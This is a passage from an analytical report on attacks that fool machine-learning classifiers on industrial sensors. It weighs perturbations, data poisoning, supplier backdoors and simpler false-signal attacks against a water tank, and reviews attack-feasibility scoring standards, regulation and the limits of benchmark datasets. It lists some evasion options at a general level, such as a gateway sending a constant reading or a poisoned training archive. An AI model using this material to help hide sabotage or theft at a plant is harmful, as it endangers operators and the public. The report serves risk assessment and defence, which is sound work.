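The attack works when a stream of messages spans several windows and some messages fall close to a boundary. On sparse traffic, some of its success comes from emptying a window, which leaves the classifier nothing to label. Larger shifts are easier to detect. In tests on the backdoor traffic, the attack evaded a combination of four timing checks 84% of the time with the smallest shifts and 34% of the time with the largest.

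Ennaji and colleagues compared their Phantom State Attack, which uses no queries, with an attack that repeatedly changes the five numbers and queries the classifier. On the backdoor traffic, the query-based attack succeeded substantially more often but needed 29,120 queries. Across seven kinds of traffic, it needed between 10 and 328,870. These counts come from a single run against one classifier. The query-based attack could choose combinations of numbers that no real traffic would produce, an unfair advantage that partly explains its higher success rate.

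This attack would be little use against the tank's sensor classifier. The level rises by half a millimetre a second, so delaying a reading by a second would change the reported level by only that much. Sensors that report at perfectly regular intervals also have no natural variation in timing that could hide a delay. The method could still help an intruder stay on the plant's network unnoticed, which would make it less risky to spend longer preparing another attack.

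### Evidence that attackers prefer simple methods

Apruzzese and colleagues, from universities and companies including Meta, argue that attackers who face a classifier usually get past it with guesswork and knowledge of their trade. They base this on case studies from online security.

At Facebook, a spammer has to pass four layers of checks. The first checks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour such as posting too quickly. Classifiers examine the picture or text only in the fourth layer, and researchers usually attack these classifiers. A blocked spammer doesn't find out which layer was responsible. Many laboratory attacks also depend on rapid queries, which the first layer is likely to flag.

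For another case study, they examined web pages that had confused a commercial phishing detector, which marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022. Two of the researchers went through about half of these until they had found 100 possible adversarial examples. These pages used simple tricks, such as blurring the company's logo (23 pages), cropping it (20), or leaving out the company's name (16). The researchers could not prove that no attacker had used gradients, but nothing about the pages required them. However, the sample included only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would have missed any phishing page that the detector confidently scored as harmless.

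A 2021 competition shows why the number of queries is a poor measure of how much work an attack takes. Contestants had to change ten phishing pages so that seven detectors accepted them all, and the rules rewarded using the fewest queries. The winning team of two used 320 queries and finished on day 42. A contestant working alone used 608 but finished on day 12. If all three people had worked throughout, the winners would have put in seven times as much labour. Nobody recorded their working hours, and the winners made their first submission only on day 31, so the true ratio is unknown. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, probably with an automated method that took little human effort.

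Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 27% did not mention costs, and only 20% ran experiments on real machine-learning systems. They want researchers to include costs in every threat model, in three steps. Researchers would first compare the attacker's likely gain with the cost of the attack, including skilled labour, to judge how likely an attack is. They would then combine that likelihood with the damage to estimate the risk, and finally compare the risk with the price of a defence.

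The simplest attacks make blind changes, without any knowledge of the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls these the most practical attacks on network detectors. elShehaby and Matrawy agree that they are practical, but warn that a blind change can make malicious traffic easier to detect. An attacker who gets no feedback would not know this had happened.

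### Why past attackers may be a poor guide

The phishing pages can also support the opposite conclusion. Phishers blurred and cropped logos because detectors had started to check them. They adapted once classifiers threatened their income, and they used the easiest method that worked. If plants come to depend on classifiers and block the simple tricks, more elaborate attacks may become worthwhile.

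Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a 2022 Twitter argument about the cost of attacks. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, not computing an adversarial example. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if somebody used them at scale. Battista Biggio, who helped found the field, replied that such research still makes attacks harder by exposing insecure designs.

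Berlin's argument is strong for malware, because a security company sees the same attack on thousands of computers and can learn to recognise it. It is weaker for a plant, because a saboteur may need to succeed only once, at one site, and no other victim would have seen the attack first.

Wider use of the same classifier would also let attackers spread their costs. If it costs F to find a weakness in a product and v to adapt the attack to each site, attacking n sites costs F/n + v per site. Suppose F is $200,000 and v is $1,000. Attacking one site would cost $201,000, but attacking 200 would cost $2,000 per site. v could be high because plants differ in their sensors, equipment and operating schedules, and it would be higher still if the supplier trained a separate model for each site.

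### How AI agents change preparation costs

AI agents could take over some of the preparation, such as reading manuals and project files, writing code and training a copy of the detector. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that AI tools have made intrusions faster and cheaper, but its findings do not cover perturbations of sensor readings, so it is still uncertain how much time and money AI would save in this kind of attack.

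Research from 2026 suggests that the specialist part of the work is already becoming easier to automate. The attacker that ud din and colleagues studied trained a network on recorded vehicle traffic and needed no model of the vehicle or its detector. An agent that could run such software would reduce the need for a control engineer. But it could not speed up the plant, so if the tank goes through one filling cycle a day, a week of recording would still capture only seven cycles. The agent would also have to obtain access, and its live trials could still set off alarms.

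With agents, the simpler attacks would also take less time to prepare. Suppose a perturbation takes 100 hours to prepare and a simple false signal takes 5, and agents cut both by 90%. The perturbation still takes 20 times as long, but the difference falls from 95 hours to 9.5. An attacker willing to spend up to 20 extra hours to stay hidden longer would now choose the perturbation.

### What else the same access allows

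The best use of an attacker's access depends on the goal. The options below assume the attacker can change the tank's level reading.

| Option | What else it requires | Goal it suits | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the sensor | Nothing | Disruption | The missing readings |
| Send a constant value | A believable value | Hiding changes in a steady process | Flow readings that don't match |
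| Open the inlet valve | Write access to the controller | Overflow | The true level, unless the attacker falsifies it too |
| Delete the alarm | Write access to the SCADA server | Theft or overflow | A routine test of the alarm |
| Corrupt the training data | Write access to the archive, and time until the next retraining | Repeated theft | Comparison with a protected copy |
| Compute a perturbation | Knowledge of the classifier | Theft with limited control of the readings | An independent measurement |

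An attacker who wants disruption can stop the sensor, much as the attackers in Poland stopped the PLCs. A thief can't do this, because missing readings would bring an engineer to the tank. Replacing a sensor's readings with a constant value has evaded detectors that check each sensor separately, but at the tank the constant value would contradict the flow meter readings.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) uses a medical example to show that an attacker with wide access doesn't need a subtle attack. Researchers have shown that small changes to a medical scan can reverse a computer's diagnosis. But someone who could reach the scan undetected could more easily change the diagnosis in the patient's record. Similarly, a thief with access to the tank's archive could edit the leak report instead of fooling the classifier.

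A patient thief could corrupt the training data, which requires no calculations during the theft but may mean altering a lot of data. Most poisoning studies that Grosse and colleagues considered assume that the attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the training set. If the tank's classifier learned from a year of records, 10% would be more than five weeks of readings. In the survey, 71.6% of respondents gave outsiders no access to their training data, and 6.6% made it public.

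An attacker could also work through a supplier. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) took a model that somebody else had trained and adapted it to their own data. Such a model could contain a backdoor, which makes it give a chosen label whenever a particular pattern appears in the input. The attacker would still need enough control over the sensor to produce that pattern.

Raff and colleagues consider poisoning unrealistic against an average company. They recommend that companies digitally sign each record and its label, so that any later change can be detected. This would stop a thief from editing the tank's archive, but not from falsifying the level reading before it reaches the archive, because the system would then sign the false reading as genuine. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could poison data at the source, but expect this to be harder.

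### When a more robust classifier is worth its cost

Engineers can train a classifier to resist perturbations, but this often makes it less accurate on ordinary data. Raff and colleagues calculate how much accuracy a company should be willing to give up. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary classifier, p the share of inputs that are adversarial, and z the accuracy lost by making the classifier robust. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and an error caused by an attacker costs cₐ.

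They assume that every hostile input fools the ordinary classifier. In their equation, the robust classifier gets hostile inputs wrong only as often as normal ones. The two classifiers have the same expected cost when

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = (1 − A + z) · [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp].

Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = cₐpA / [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp].

If the ordinary classifier is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are hostile and all errors do equal harm, the robust classifier can be less accurate by at most z = 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.95 percentage points. It must therefore be at least 94.05% accurate. If an error on a hostile input does 100 times as much harm as one on an ordinary input, z rises to 0.95/1.99, or about 48 points.

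| Share of hostile inputs | Limit if errors cost the same | Limit if hostile errors cost 100 times more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 points | 47.7 points |
| One eight-hour night a year at the tank (0.09%) | 0.087 points | 8.0 points |
| One in a million | 0.000095 points | 0.0095 points |

The tank's classifier labels about 31.5 million windows a year, so if one in a million is hostile, the hostile readings add up to about half a minute. At that rate, giving up one percentage point of accuracy would make sense only if an error caused by an attack did about 10,600 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

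These costs are per label, so the damage from an attack has to be divided by the number of windows it falsifies. If 1,000 falsified windows lead to an overflow that does $50,000 of damage, each hostile error costs $50, which is 100 times the cost of an ordinary error at 50 cents. The night's theft of $17 covers 28,800 windows, so each hostile error costs less than a tenth of a cent. If the thief were the plant's only threat, robustness would hardly be worth any loss of accuracy.

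The formula also leaves out the cost of training, and Raff and colleagues warn that robust training can require 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. They conclude that most companies should first use cheaper protections, such as hand-written rules around the classifier, regular retraining and random checks of its labels. They make an exception for products that attackers can buy and take apart, where they consider robust training one of the few workable remedies. Researchers once took apart an antivirus program and found text that made it accept malicious files.

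Making a classifier more robust does not always reduce its accuracy. At CERN, further training on altered windows slightly raised the network's accuracy on clean data. When accuracy does not fall, the decision depends only on whether the benefit justifies the extra training. Protection against even a rare attack or an unlucky combination of noise might be enough.

The share of hostile inputs is the hardest number to estimate, but random checks can set an upper limit. If staff compared 3,000 randomly chosen windows with an independent gauge and found no false readings, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one window in 1,000 was hostile. To show that the share was below one in a million, they would need to check about three million windows. For rare attacks, staff therefore have to rely on judgements about who could get access and what they would gain.

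## How engineers and regulators rate an attack's feasibility

A manufacturer seeking approval for a product has to document its judgements about possible attackers, often before anyone has attacked the product. Several standards turn these judgements into scores or levels. They cover access and the resources an attacker needs in some detail, but their designers did not have machine-learning errors in mind.

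### Points for five factors

Evaluators who certify the security of IT products follow Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). They estimate the effort an attack requires, called its "attack potential", by scoring five factors and adding the scores. A high total means the attack is difficult.

Carmakers use an adapted version. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, offers it as one of three example methods. A UN regulation requires a risk assessment of the whole vehicle before approval. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reproduces the point values from ISO/SAE 21434.

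| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, from looking for a weakness to carrying out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
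| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Engineers then combine the feasibility rating with the severity of the damage to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

Common Criteria uses the same points for most factors but divides time more finely, so an attack that takes six weeks gets 7 points for time instead of 17. It describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them to the type of product. One such adaptation is *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

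### Three attacks on the tank

Suppose the thief wants to draw 0.3 litres a second for one night without the classifier labelling it a leak. The gateway that passes readings from the PLC to the monitoring network is connected to the internet and still has its default password.

In the first attack, the thief breaks into the gateway and makes it report a constant outlet flow of 1.8 litres a second, which matches the true rise in level while the pumps run steadily. In the second, the gateway adds a computed perturbation of at most 2 millimetres to the level readings. In the third, the thief uses radio waves, without network access, to raise the outlet meter's reading by 0.3 litres a second. The scores assume that all three attacks work, although the second and third are less certain to.

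| Factor | Constant value | Computed perturbation | Signal injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A few days: 1 | Six weeks: 17 | Three months: 17 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert in machine learning: 6 | Expert in radio engineering: 6 |
| Knowledge | The plant's signal list, which contractors also have: 3 | The classifier and its preprocessing, which the supplier shares in confidence: 3 | The meter's public data sheet: 0 |
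| Window | Less than a day on the gateway: 1 | Two weeks of recording: 4 | A month of tuning beside the wiring: 10 |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer: 0 | Purpose-written attack software: 4 | A transmitter and amplifier: 4 |
| Total and feasibility, ISO/SAE 21434 | 8, high | 34, very low | 37, very low |
| Total and potential required, Common Criteria | 8, basic | 24, high | 30, beyond high |

The perturbation rates "high" under Common Criteria, the second most difficult band, and "very low" feasibility under the vehicle standard. These ratings are not equivalent, because Common Criteria's "high" covers the same point totals as the vehicle standard's "low". The ratings differ only because the two scales assign different points to six weeks of work.

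Changing one assumption at a time shows which matters most on the vehicle standard's scale.

| Changed assumption | Computed perturbation | Signal injection |
|---|---|---|
| The work takes one month | 21, low | 24, low |
| A proficient attacker is enough | 31, very low | 34, very low |
| All the information is public | 31, very low | 37, very low |
| Access is unlimited | 30, very low | 27, very low |
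| Standard equipment is enough | 30, very low | 33, very low |

Time affects both totals most, and it is the only factor that, changed alone, lifts either attack out of the lowest band. The scale jumps from 4 points to 17 at one month, so finishing the perturbation two weeks sooner lowers the total by 13 points. Few people could predict to within two weeks how long such an attack would take, so the "very low" rating could easily change.

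The rating of the constant-value attack depends more on access. If the gateway had no internet connection and the thief needed weeks of visits to a guarded building, the window of opportunity would be rated difficult and the total would rise to 17, which is medium feasibility.

### The first attacker and those who follow

The six-week estimate applies to someone who has to invent the attack. A second thief might download the finished software and need less skill. If the software needed only a few days of recordings instead of two weeks, the attack might take only a week. The scores would then be 1 for time, 3 for expertise, 3 for knowledge, 4 for the window and 0 for equipment, for a total of 11, which would make the attack highly feasible.

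Common Criteria notes that freely distributed tools can replace expertise. A related method for smart cards scores the effort of creating an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction, and Breier and Hou show how much it affects the score, using an attack in which electromagnetic pulses make a car's computer skip a security check. Developing the attack on one's own car scores 27. Repeating it scores 11 on one's own car, 15 in a workshop, and 21 if the attacker has to tamper with somebody else's car unnoticed. The same attack can therefore receive any of the four feasibility ratings.

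They recommend rating an attack by how hard it is for someone copying it, unless evidence shows that the difficult work must be repeated for each new target. At the tank, this depends on whether a perturbation developed at one site works at another. Most of the attacks that Zizzo and colleagues built also evaded a second detector trained on the same data. Two plants would have different data, which should make attacks harder to transfer, unless a supplier installed the same trained model at both.

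Breier and Hou also object to unsupported claims of difficulty. A feasibility rating of "very low" implies that the target strongly resists the attack, even if nobody has tested it. They would not count this resistance in the rating until the manufacturer had evidence beyond a description of the design. Their rule covers hardware attacks, but it would also suit classifiers. If the tank's supplier had never tested the model against perturbations, the plant would use the follower's score of 11 instead of the first attacker's 34.

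### When an easier attack makes a harder one irrelevant

Breier and Hou give a formal counterpart to the condition of choice. In their definition, attack P′ dominates attack P if P′ can cause all the damage that P can and scores no higher on any of the five factors. An engineer can ignore P while P′ remains possible, because P cannot raise the overall risk.

The constant-value attack scores (1, 3, 3, 1, 0) and the perturbation attack scores (17, 6, 3, 4, 4). Both hide one night's theft, and the constant-value attack scores no higher on any factor, so it dominates the perturbation attack. It does not dominate signal injection, even though its total is 29 points lower, because it requires the restricted signal list and signal injection requires only public information.

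The constant value could stop dominating the perturbation in two ways. If the operators added a second flow meter that exposed the constant value, they would have to rate the perturbation again. If the perturbation kept working when the pumps changed speed, it could hide thefts that the constant value could not, so neither attack would dominate the other.

Published attacks on car parts suggest that easier routes are common. Of the ten that Breier and Hou examined, seven used a mechanism for debugging, programming, starting, diagnosing or updating the device, and only four attacked a cryptographic calculation. These were research demonstrations, so they don't show which routes criminals prefer.

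The vehicle standard's two other methods are too coarse for this comparison. One is based only on where the attacker has to be, with any attack through a network rated "high" and any that needs physical access rated "very low". The constant value and the perturbation both pass through the gateway, so both would rate "high". The other, based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, also takes into account how complicated an attack is, but still puts every attack with physical access in the lowest band. Signal injection fits neither method well, because the attacker has to be near the sensor but may never touch it.

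### How far raters agree

The worked example in Common Criteria's methodology shows how easy it is to miscount points. An attacker guesses a four-digit pass number from 5,026 possibilities, at 60 attempts an hour, and succeeds after 42 hours on average. The example gives this attack a total of 1, but the time alone is worth one point and the "easy" access in the description is worth another, which makes 2. The methodology also defines easy access as lasting less than a day, so 42 hours should count as moderate and bring the total to 5. All these totals are far below the threshold of 10, so the mistake doesn't matter here, but a similar one could change the rating of an attack with 23 points.

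Engineers in the car industry have reported the same problem in practice. Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who found that attack-potential ratings were inconsistent and often unrealistic, and that analysts interpreted the window of opportunity very differently.

A test of another scoring system gave a better result. For *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated threats to AI agents that make payments. Pairs of raters put a threat in the same severity band 92.3% of the time, and 111 of 120 ratings matched those of an earlier rater. The 92.3% figure does not correct for agreement by chance. The questionnaire also specified the system's design for each threat, so the raters did not have to settle the kind of question that matters most at the tank, such as whether the work takes four weeks or six. Even high agreement would not make the ratings right, because raters can share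 a mistaken assumption.

Software can make scoring more consistent without solving this problem. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes a program that scores each attack method on the vehicle standard's five factors. If a program assumed that every perturbation took six weeks, its scores would be consistent, but they would underestimate the attack's feasibility for anyone with a ready-made tool.

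### What the scores leave out

None of the five factors measures how reliably an attack works. Evaluators can count repeated attempts as extra time, but retrying does not help the water thief, who has to keep the label normal all night. Common Criteria lets evaluators depart from the score when an attack relies on unlikely chance events, but gives no rule for doing so.

According to Breier and Hou's summary, Schröder and Breier studied machine-learning models in automated driving. They measured an attack's damage and the attacker's effort with separate indicators, and concluded that a single value could not express the effort.

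The points also leave out motivation. According to Common Criteria, motivation is part of attack potential, but it is hard to turn into a probability of attack except in extreme cases. A score of 8 therefore means that the theft would be easy, even if $17 worth of water is too little to motivate anyone to attempt it.

A certified product may also not have been evaluated against perturbations. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish certification body, explains that an evaluation against attackers with basic potential does not consider attacks that need moderate potential or more. Evaluators working at the two lowest of Common Criteria's five levels of vulnerability analysis are not expected to know the research presented at conferences, where much of the work on adversarial attacks appears.

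### Security levels for industrial plants

Under IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, engineers rate a plant's protection rather than an attack's feasibility. They divide the plant's equipment into zones, choose a target security level for each, and compare it with the level the zone achieves.

| Security level | Attacker the protection should stop | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
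|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes a breach casually or by accident | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker | Simple | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | A deliberate attacker | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | A deliberate attacker | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

Unlike attack potential, these levels include motivation. They also avoid false precision because nobody has to estimate how many weeks an attack would take. But the boundary between "low" and "moderate" motivation is just as debatable.

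In the tank example, the thief who uses a default password to send a constant value roughly fits level 2. The perturbation requires sophisticated means, which suggests level 3, but the attacker who designs it may know a lot about machine learning and little about control systems, and the levels have no separate grade for that combination. This hardly matters for the gateway, because strong authentication would keep out both attackers, though it would not stop radio waves aimed at the outlet meter.

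### Why the FDA does not ask how often attacks have happened

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale. Its non-binding guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026), advises manufacturers against estimating the likelihood of an attack from historical data or modelling. Past failures help safety engineers estimate how likely a part is to wear out, but an attacker chooses when and where to strike. The FDA therefore asks about exploitability, or whether someone could use a weakness.

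The guidance recommends that manufacturers treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that an adversary can alter, drop and replay the data on them. Under that assumption, the maker of a heart monitor that sends readings over the network for classification could not dismiss an attack on the grounds that outsiders should not have access. It would still have to work out whether false readings could pass for real ones and how a wrong label would affect the patient.

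Manufacturers can assume the worst case and add protection, or justify a less severe rating that holds for the device's whole life. The FDA expects weaknesses to become easier to exploit over time, so if a hired tester can exploit one, criminals probably will be able to later. The amount of work should match the risk, so a simple thermometer with no connections needs little security documentation, while one that feeds a safety-critical control loop needs much more.

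The opposing view is that companies should spend their money on attacks that happen and can ignore those nobody has seen. Past experience puts some limit on the risk. Suppose 10,000 plants had used sensor classifiers for five years without a perturbation attack. If attacks occurred independently and at a constant rate, an analyst could be 95% confident that the rate was below 3 in 50,000 plant-years, or about 0.6 attacks a year across all the plants.

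That limit assumes that investigators would recognise every attack. If they recognised only one in ten, the limit would rise to six a year. The assumption of a constant rate is even weaker, because one published tool could let many people use a method that nobody used before. Cars can stay on the road for well over a decade, and a manufacturer can't assume that attackers will learn nothing new in that time.

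The historical argument therefore suits decisions that a company can quickly reverse, such as which alarms to monitor this year, better than the design of a device that will be hard to change. But exploitability does not show which of many possible attacks anyone would choose. A manufacturer who looked only at exploitability could spend heavily on defending against a perturbation and neglect a default password. The FDA partly guards against this by telling manufacturers to design out weaknesses that attackers are already known to exploit.

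### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit weaknesses and alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks specific to AI. The article lists poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err among these attacks.

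The duty requires only measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, so a supplier could argue that an isolated network and a float switch protect the tank better than a robust classifier would. The reference to third parties may also leave a gap, because an owner who falsifies their own device's readings is not clearly a third party.

These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 15.

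| Kind of high-risk system | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Through the machinery law instead, with comparable requirements due by 2 August 2028 |

Whether the amended Act covers the tank's classifier depends on what the classifier does. The Act defines a safety component as a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or one whose failure would endanger them. At a water utility, a classifier that stops the inflow before a dangerous overflow would probably qualify, but one that only helps schedule maintenance probably would not, unless its failure could endanger someone.

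If a type of system is already on the market before the rules apply, it can stay there and suppliers can sell more units, as long as the design does not change significantly. For regulated products, the Commission can also limit how Article 15 applies where another EU law gives at least the same protection.

Suppliers have little official guidance on proving that a classifier meets the requirement. A supplier that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for these systems, and it covers quality management.

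The science is also unsettled. In its 2025 taxonomy, NIST describes designing defences against adversarial attacks as ad hoc and fallible, because many tasks still lack learning algorithms with proven security. It also warns that researchers use different assumptions and methods, which makes their results hard to compare. A supplier testing the tank's classifier therefore has to decide for itself which sensor readings an attacker could change, by how much and for how long, and defend those choices to a regulator.

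## How researchers argue that a laboratory attack would work in deployment

A supplier who has to show that a classifier resists attack will probably start with published attacks on similar classifiers. In some of these studies, researchers edited numbers in a file, and in others they changed the readings of working equipment. Many of the researchers call their attacks realistic. Their results are stronger evidence about deployment when the experiments include more of the path from sensor to response.

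### Six kinds of evidence

| What the researchers attack | What they can test | What they still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in a public dataset | The model's weakness, and stealth against detectors that read the same rows | Access, admissibility and consequence |
| The full software pipeline, fed with raw readings | Whether the attack survives preprocessing, which is part of admissibility | Access and consequence |
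| A simulated closed loop, where the controller reacts to the false readings | Consequence, and stealth against automatic checks | Access, and that the real process behaves like the simulated one |
| A testbed | Access, admissibility, stealth against automatic checks, and consequence on a small scale | That a full-size plant has similar networks, safeguards and staff |
| A commercial device | Access and admissibility through the real casing, filters and software | How people use the device and what else they check |
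| An operating system, with the owner's permission | Access, admissibility, stealth against real staff, and consequence up to an agreed safety limit | What would happen beyond that limit |

None of these experiments by itself tests whether an intruder would choose the attack. Even when hired testers succeed at an operating plant, they are carrying out the attack they were asked to try. To test that choice, researchers have to compare the attack with others that use the same access but take less effort.

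The order is only a rough guide. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI models that predict the results of an agent's actions, separates how direct the evidence is from how serious the outcome is. Sound that makes a real fitness tracker miscount steps is direct evidence of a minor failure, while a simulated car leaving its lane is indirect evidence of a much more serious one.

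Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, show how testing an attack through the data-processing pipeline can rule out impossible inputs. They used recordings from a hydraulic test rig with 17 channels. Software reduces each channel to five numbers, including its mean, minimum and maximum, and models use the resulting 85 numbers to judge the condition of parts such as the pump. An attack that edits those 85 numbers directly could raise a channel's minimum above its mean, which no signal can do. Chebolu and colleagues avoided this by scaling and shifting the original signal and recalculating all five numbers. At CERN, a similar check on the preprocessing removed most of a naive attack's apparent success.

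An experiment that uses testbed data can look like an attack on the testbed itself. In *Penetrating the Power Grid*, Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek criticise earlier studies for breaking the rules of real network traffic, letting attackers change any number of features, and assuming that attackers know the model fully. Their own attacker is an insider with administrator rights. They altered public recordings from a power-grid testbed and found that three common classifiers became less accurate, but the testbed equipment never received the altered values. An administrator might also have simpler options, such as switching the detector off.

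### What the public datasets record

| Dataset | Contents | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| UCR archive | Separate labelled series from many fields, such as heart traces and engine noise | None |
| SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) | Seven normal days and four days with attacks at a small water treatment plant | 36 |
| WADI | 14 normal days and two days with attacks at a small water distribution system | 15 |
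| HAI | Readings from physical equipment connected to a simulated power plant | Yes |
| Tennessee Eastman | A simulated chemical plant with built-in faults | None in the standard version |

The UCR archive lets researchers compare attacks on many kinds of signal, but it includes no controller, alarm or operator. Tennessee Eastman includes a process that responds to changes. It had been a standard test for nearly three decades when *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (2023) compared 27 deep-learning detectors on it. However, the faults it includes are accidental rather than designed to avoid detection.

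The SWaT, WADI and HAI datasets contain attacks that the testbeds' own operators carried out. Mustafa and colleagues list attempts at SWaT to overflow or drain tanks, burst pipes and stop filtration. *DKD-KAN* (2026), a study of a compact intrusion detector, reports that researchers still mostly use the 2015 SWaT recordings, although newer ones exist.

WADI has so few attacks that a single detection rate can hide important failures. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that three of the dataset's 15 attacks are documented as stealthy, with changes smaller than the normal noise. A detector that missed only those three would catch 80% of the attacks, but none that resemble a careful intruder's work.

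The recordings also leave out most of what happens on the network. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization*, found that over 95% of the SWaT messages carrying sensor values or equipment states stay at the controller level. The supervisory archive keeps only samples of the rest. If an attacker sends one value to the controller and another to the operators, a detector that reads only the archive cannot detect the difference. When Sheng and colleagues recovered the missing values from network traffic and gave them to existing detectors, the F1 score rose by up to 0.84 in four attack scenarios. Network traffic may therefore clearly reveal an attack that appears stealthy in the archive.

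Labels can be wrong too. Chebolu and colleagues cite Wu and Keogh, who found that common benchmarks contain mislabelled anomalies and others so obvious that any method would find them. If a stretch of data labelled as an anomaly is really normal, an attack that keeps the detector silent there is counted as a success even though there was no anomaly to hide.

Some metrics exaggerate how well a detector worked before the adversarial attack. Under point adjustment, if a detector flags at least one reading during an attack in the test data, researchers count every reading in that attack as detected. Suppose each attack lasts ten minutes and contains 600 readings, and 12% of all readings belong to attacks. A program that flags 1% of readings at random has a 99.8% chance of flagging at least one reading in an attack, so its adjusted F1 score would be about 0.96, although it has learned nothing.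 Defeating a detector whose good results depend on point adjustment is therefore very weak evidence that the adversarial attack would work in deployment.

### A fall to 0% on stored data

Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, report that standard attacks cut the performance of leading anomaly detectors to as low as 0%. They tested the attacks on recordings from a Mars rover, two satellites and computer servers, and on artificial data. After rescaling each channel to a standard deviation of 1, they let the attacks change every value by up to 0.1.

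An F1 score close to zero can mean that a detector misses the anomalies or, if anomalies are rare, that it flags everything. In the data from one of the satellites, 1% of the readings are anomalies. A detector that misses them all has an F1 score of 0, and one that flags every reading has a score of about 2%, because only 1% of its alarms are correct. In an example that Tariq and colleagues illustrate, the attack made the detector flag the whole input. The engineers would notice this immediately, which might suit a saboteur who wants them to lose trust in the detector but would not suit a thief who wants to avoid attention.

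The Korean space agency uses one of the detectors, and Tariq and colleagues write that they degraded deployed systems in aerospace and power plants. But they attacked recordings, and they used artificial data in place of the power-plant data, which were not public. They assume that an attacker could compromise a sensor or the link that carries its data. The experiment is good evidence that the models are fragile when an attacker can slightly change every channel at once, but it tests none of the five conditions. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) draws a similarly limited conclusion from earlier attacks on industrial detectors: good results on clean data are no evidence that a detector can resist an adversary.

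### Detectors that miss unfamiliar attacks

An attacker may not need a perturbation if the detector recognises only the attacks in its training data. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) tested this with three published detectors trained on both normal traffic and attacks. Researchers usually split such data at random into training and test sets, so the same kinds of attack appear in both, and detection rates can exceed 99%.

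The data came from a small gas pipeline with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. About 22% of its 274,628 network packets belonged to attacks, of 35 types in seven categories. Kus and colleagues left one attack category at a time out of training and tested the detectors on that category. One detector, which combines many decision trees, caught 97.8% of the malicious changes to control parameters when its training included examples of them, but only 2.2% when it did not. A neural network's recall for malicious commands that changed the state of equipment fell from 90.3% to 6.3%.

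The detectors did better when a similar attack remained in the training data. Two of them still caught almost all packets with malicious function codes, apparently because attacks in another category also used codes that never appear in normal traffic. Without specific training on false sensor readings, the detectors caught absurd pressures such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, which a simple range check would also reject, but they were much worse at recognising false pressures within the normal range.

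If a detector misses an altered attack, the perturbation may therefore not be the reason. Researchers should first check whether the detector catches unfamiliar attacks that have not been perturbed. The evidence covers only three detectors and one dataset. Kus and colleagues tried to add detectors from four other recent publications, but could not obtain the code or reproduce the reported results.

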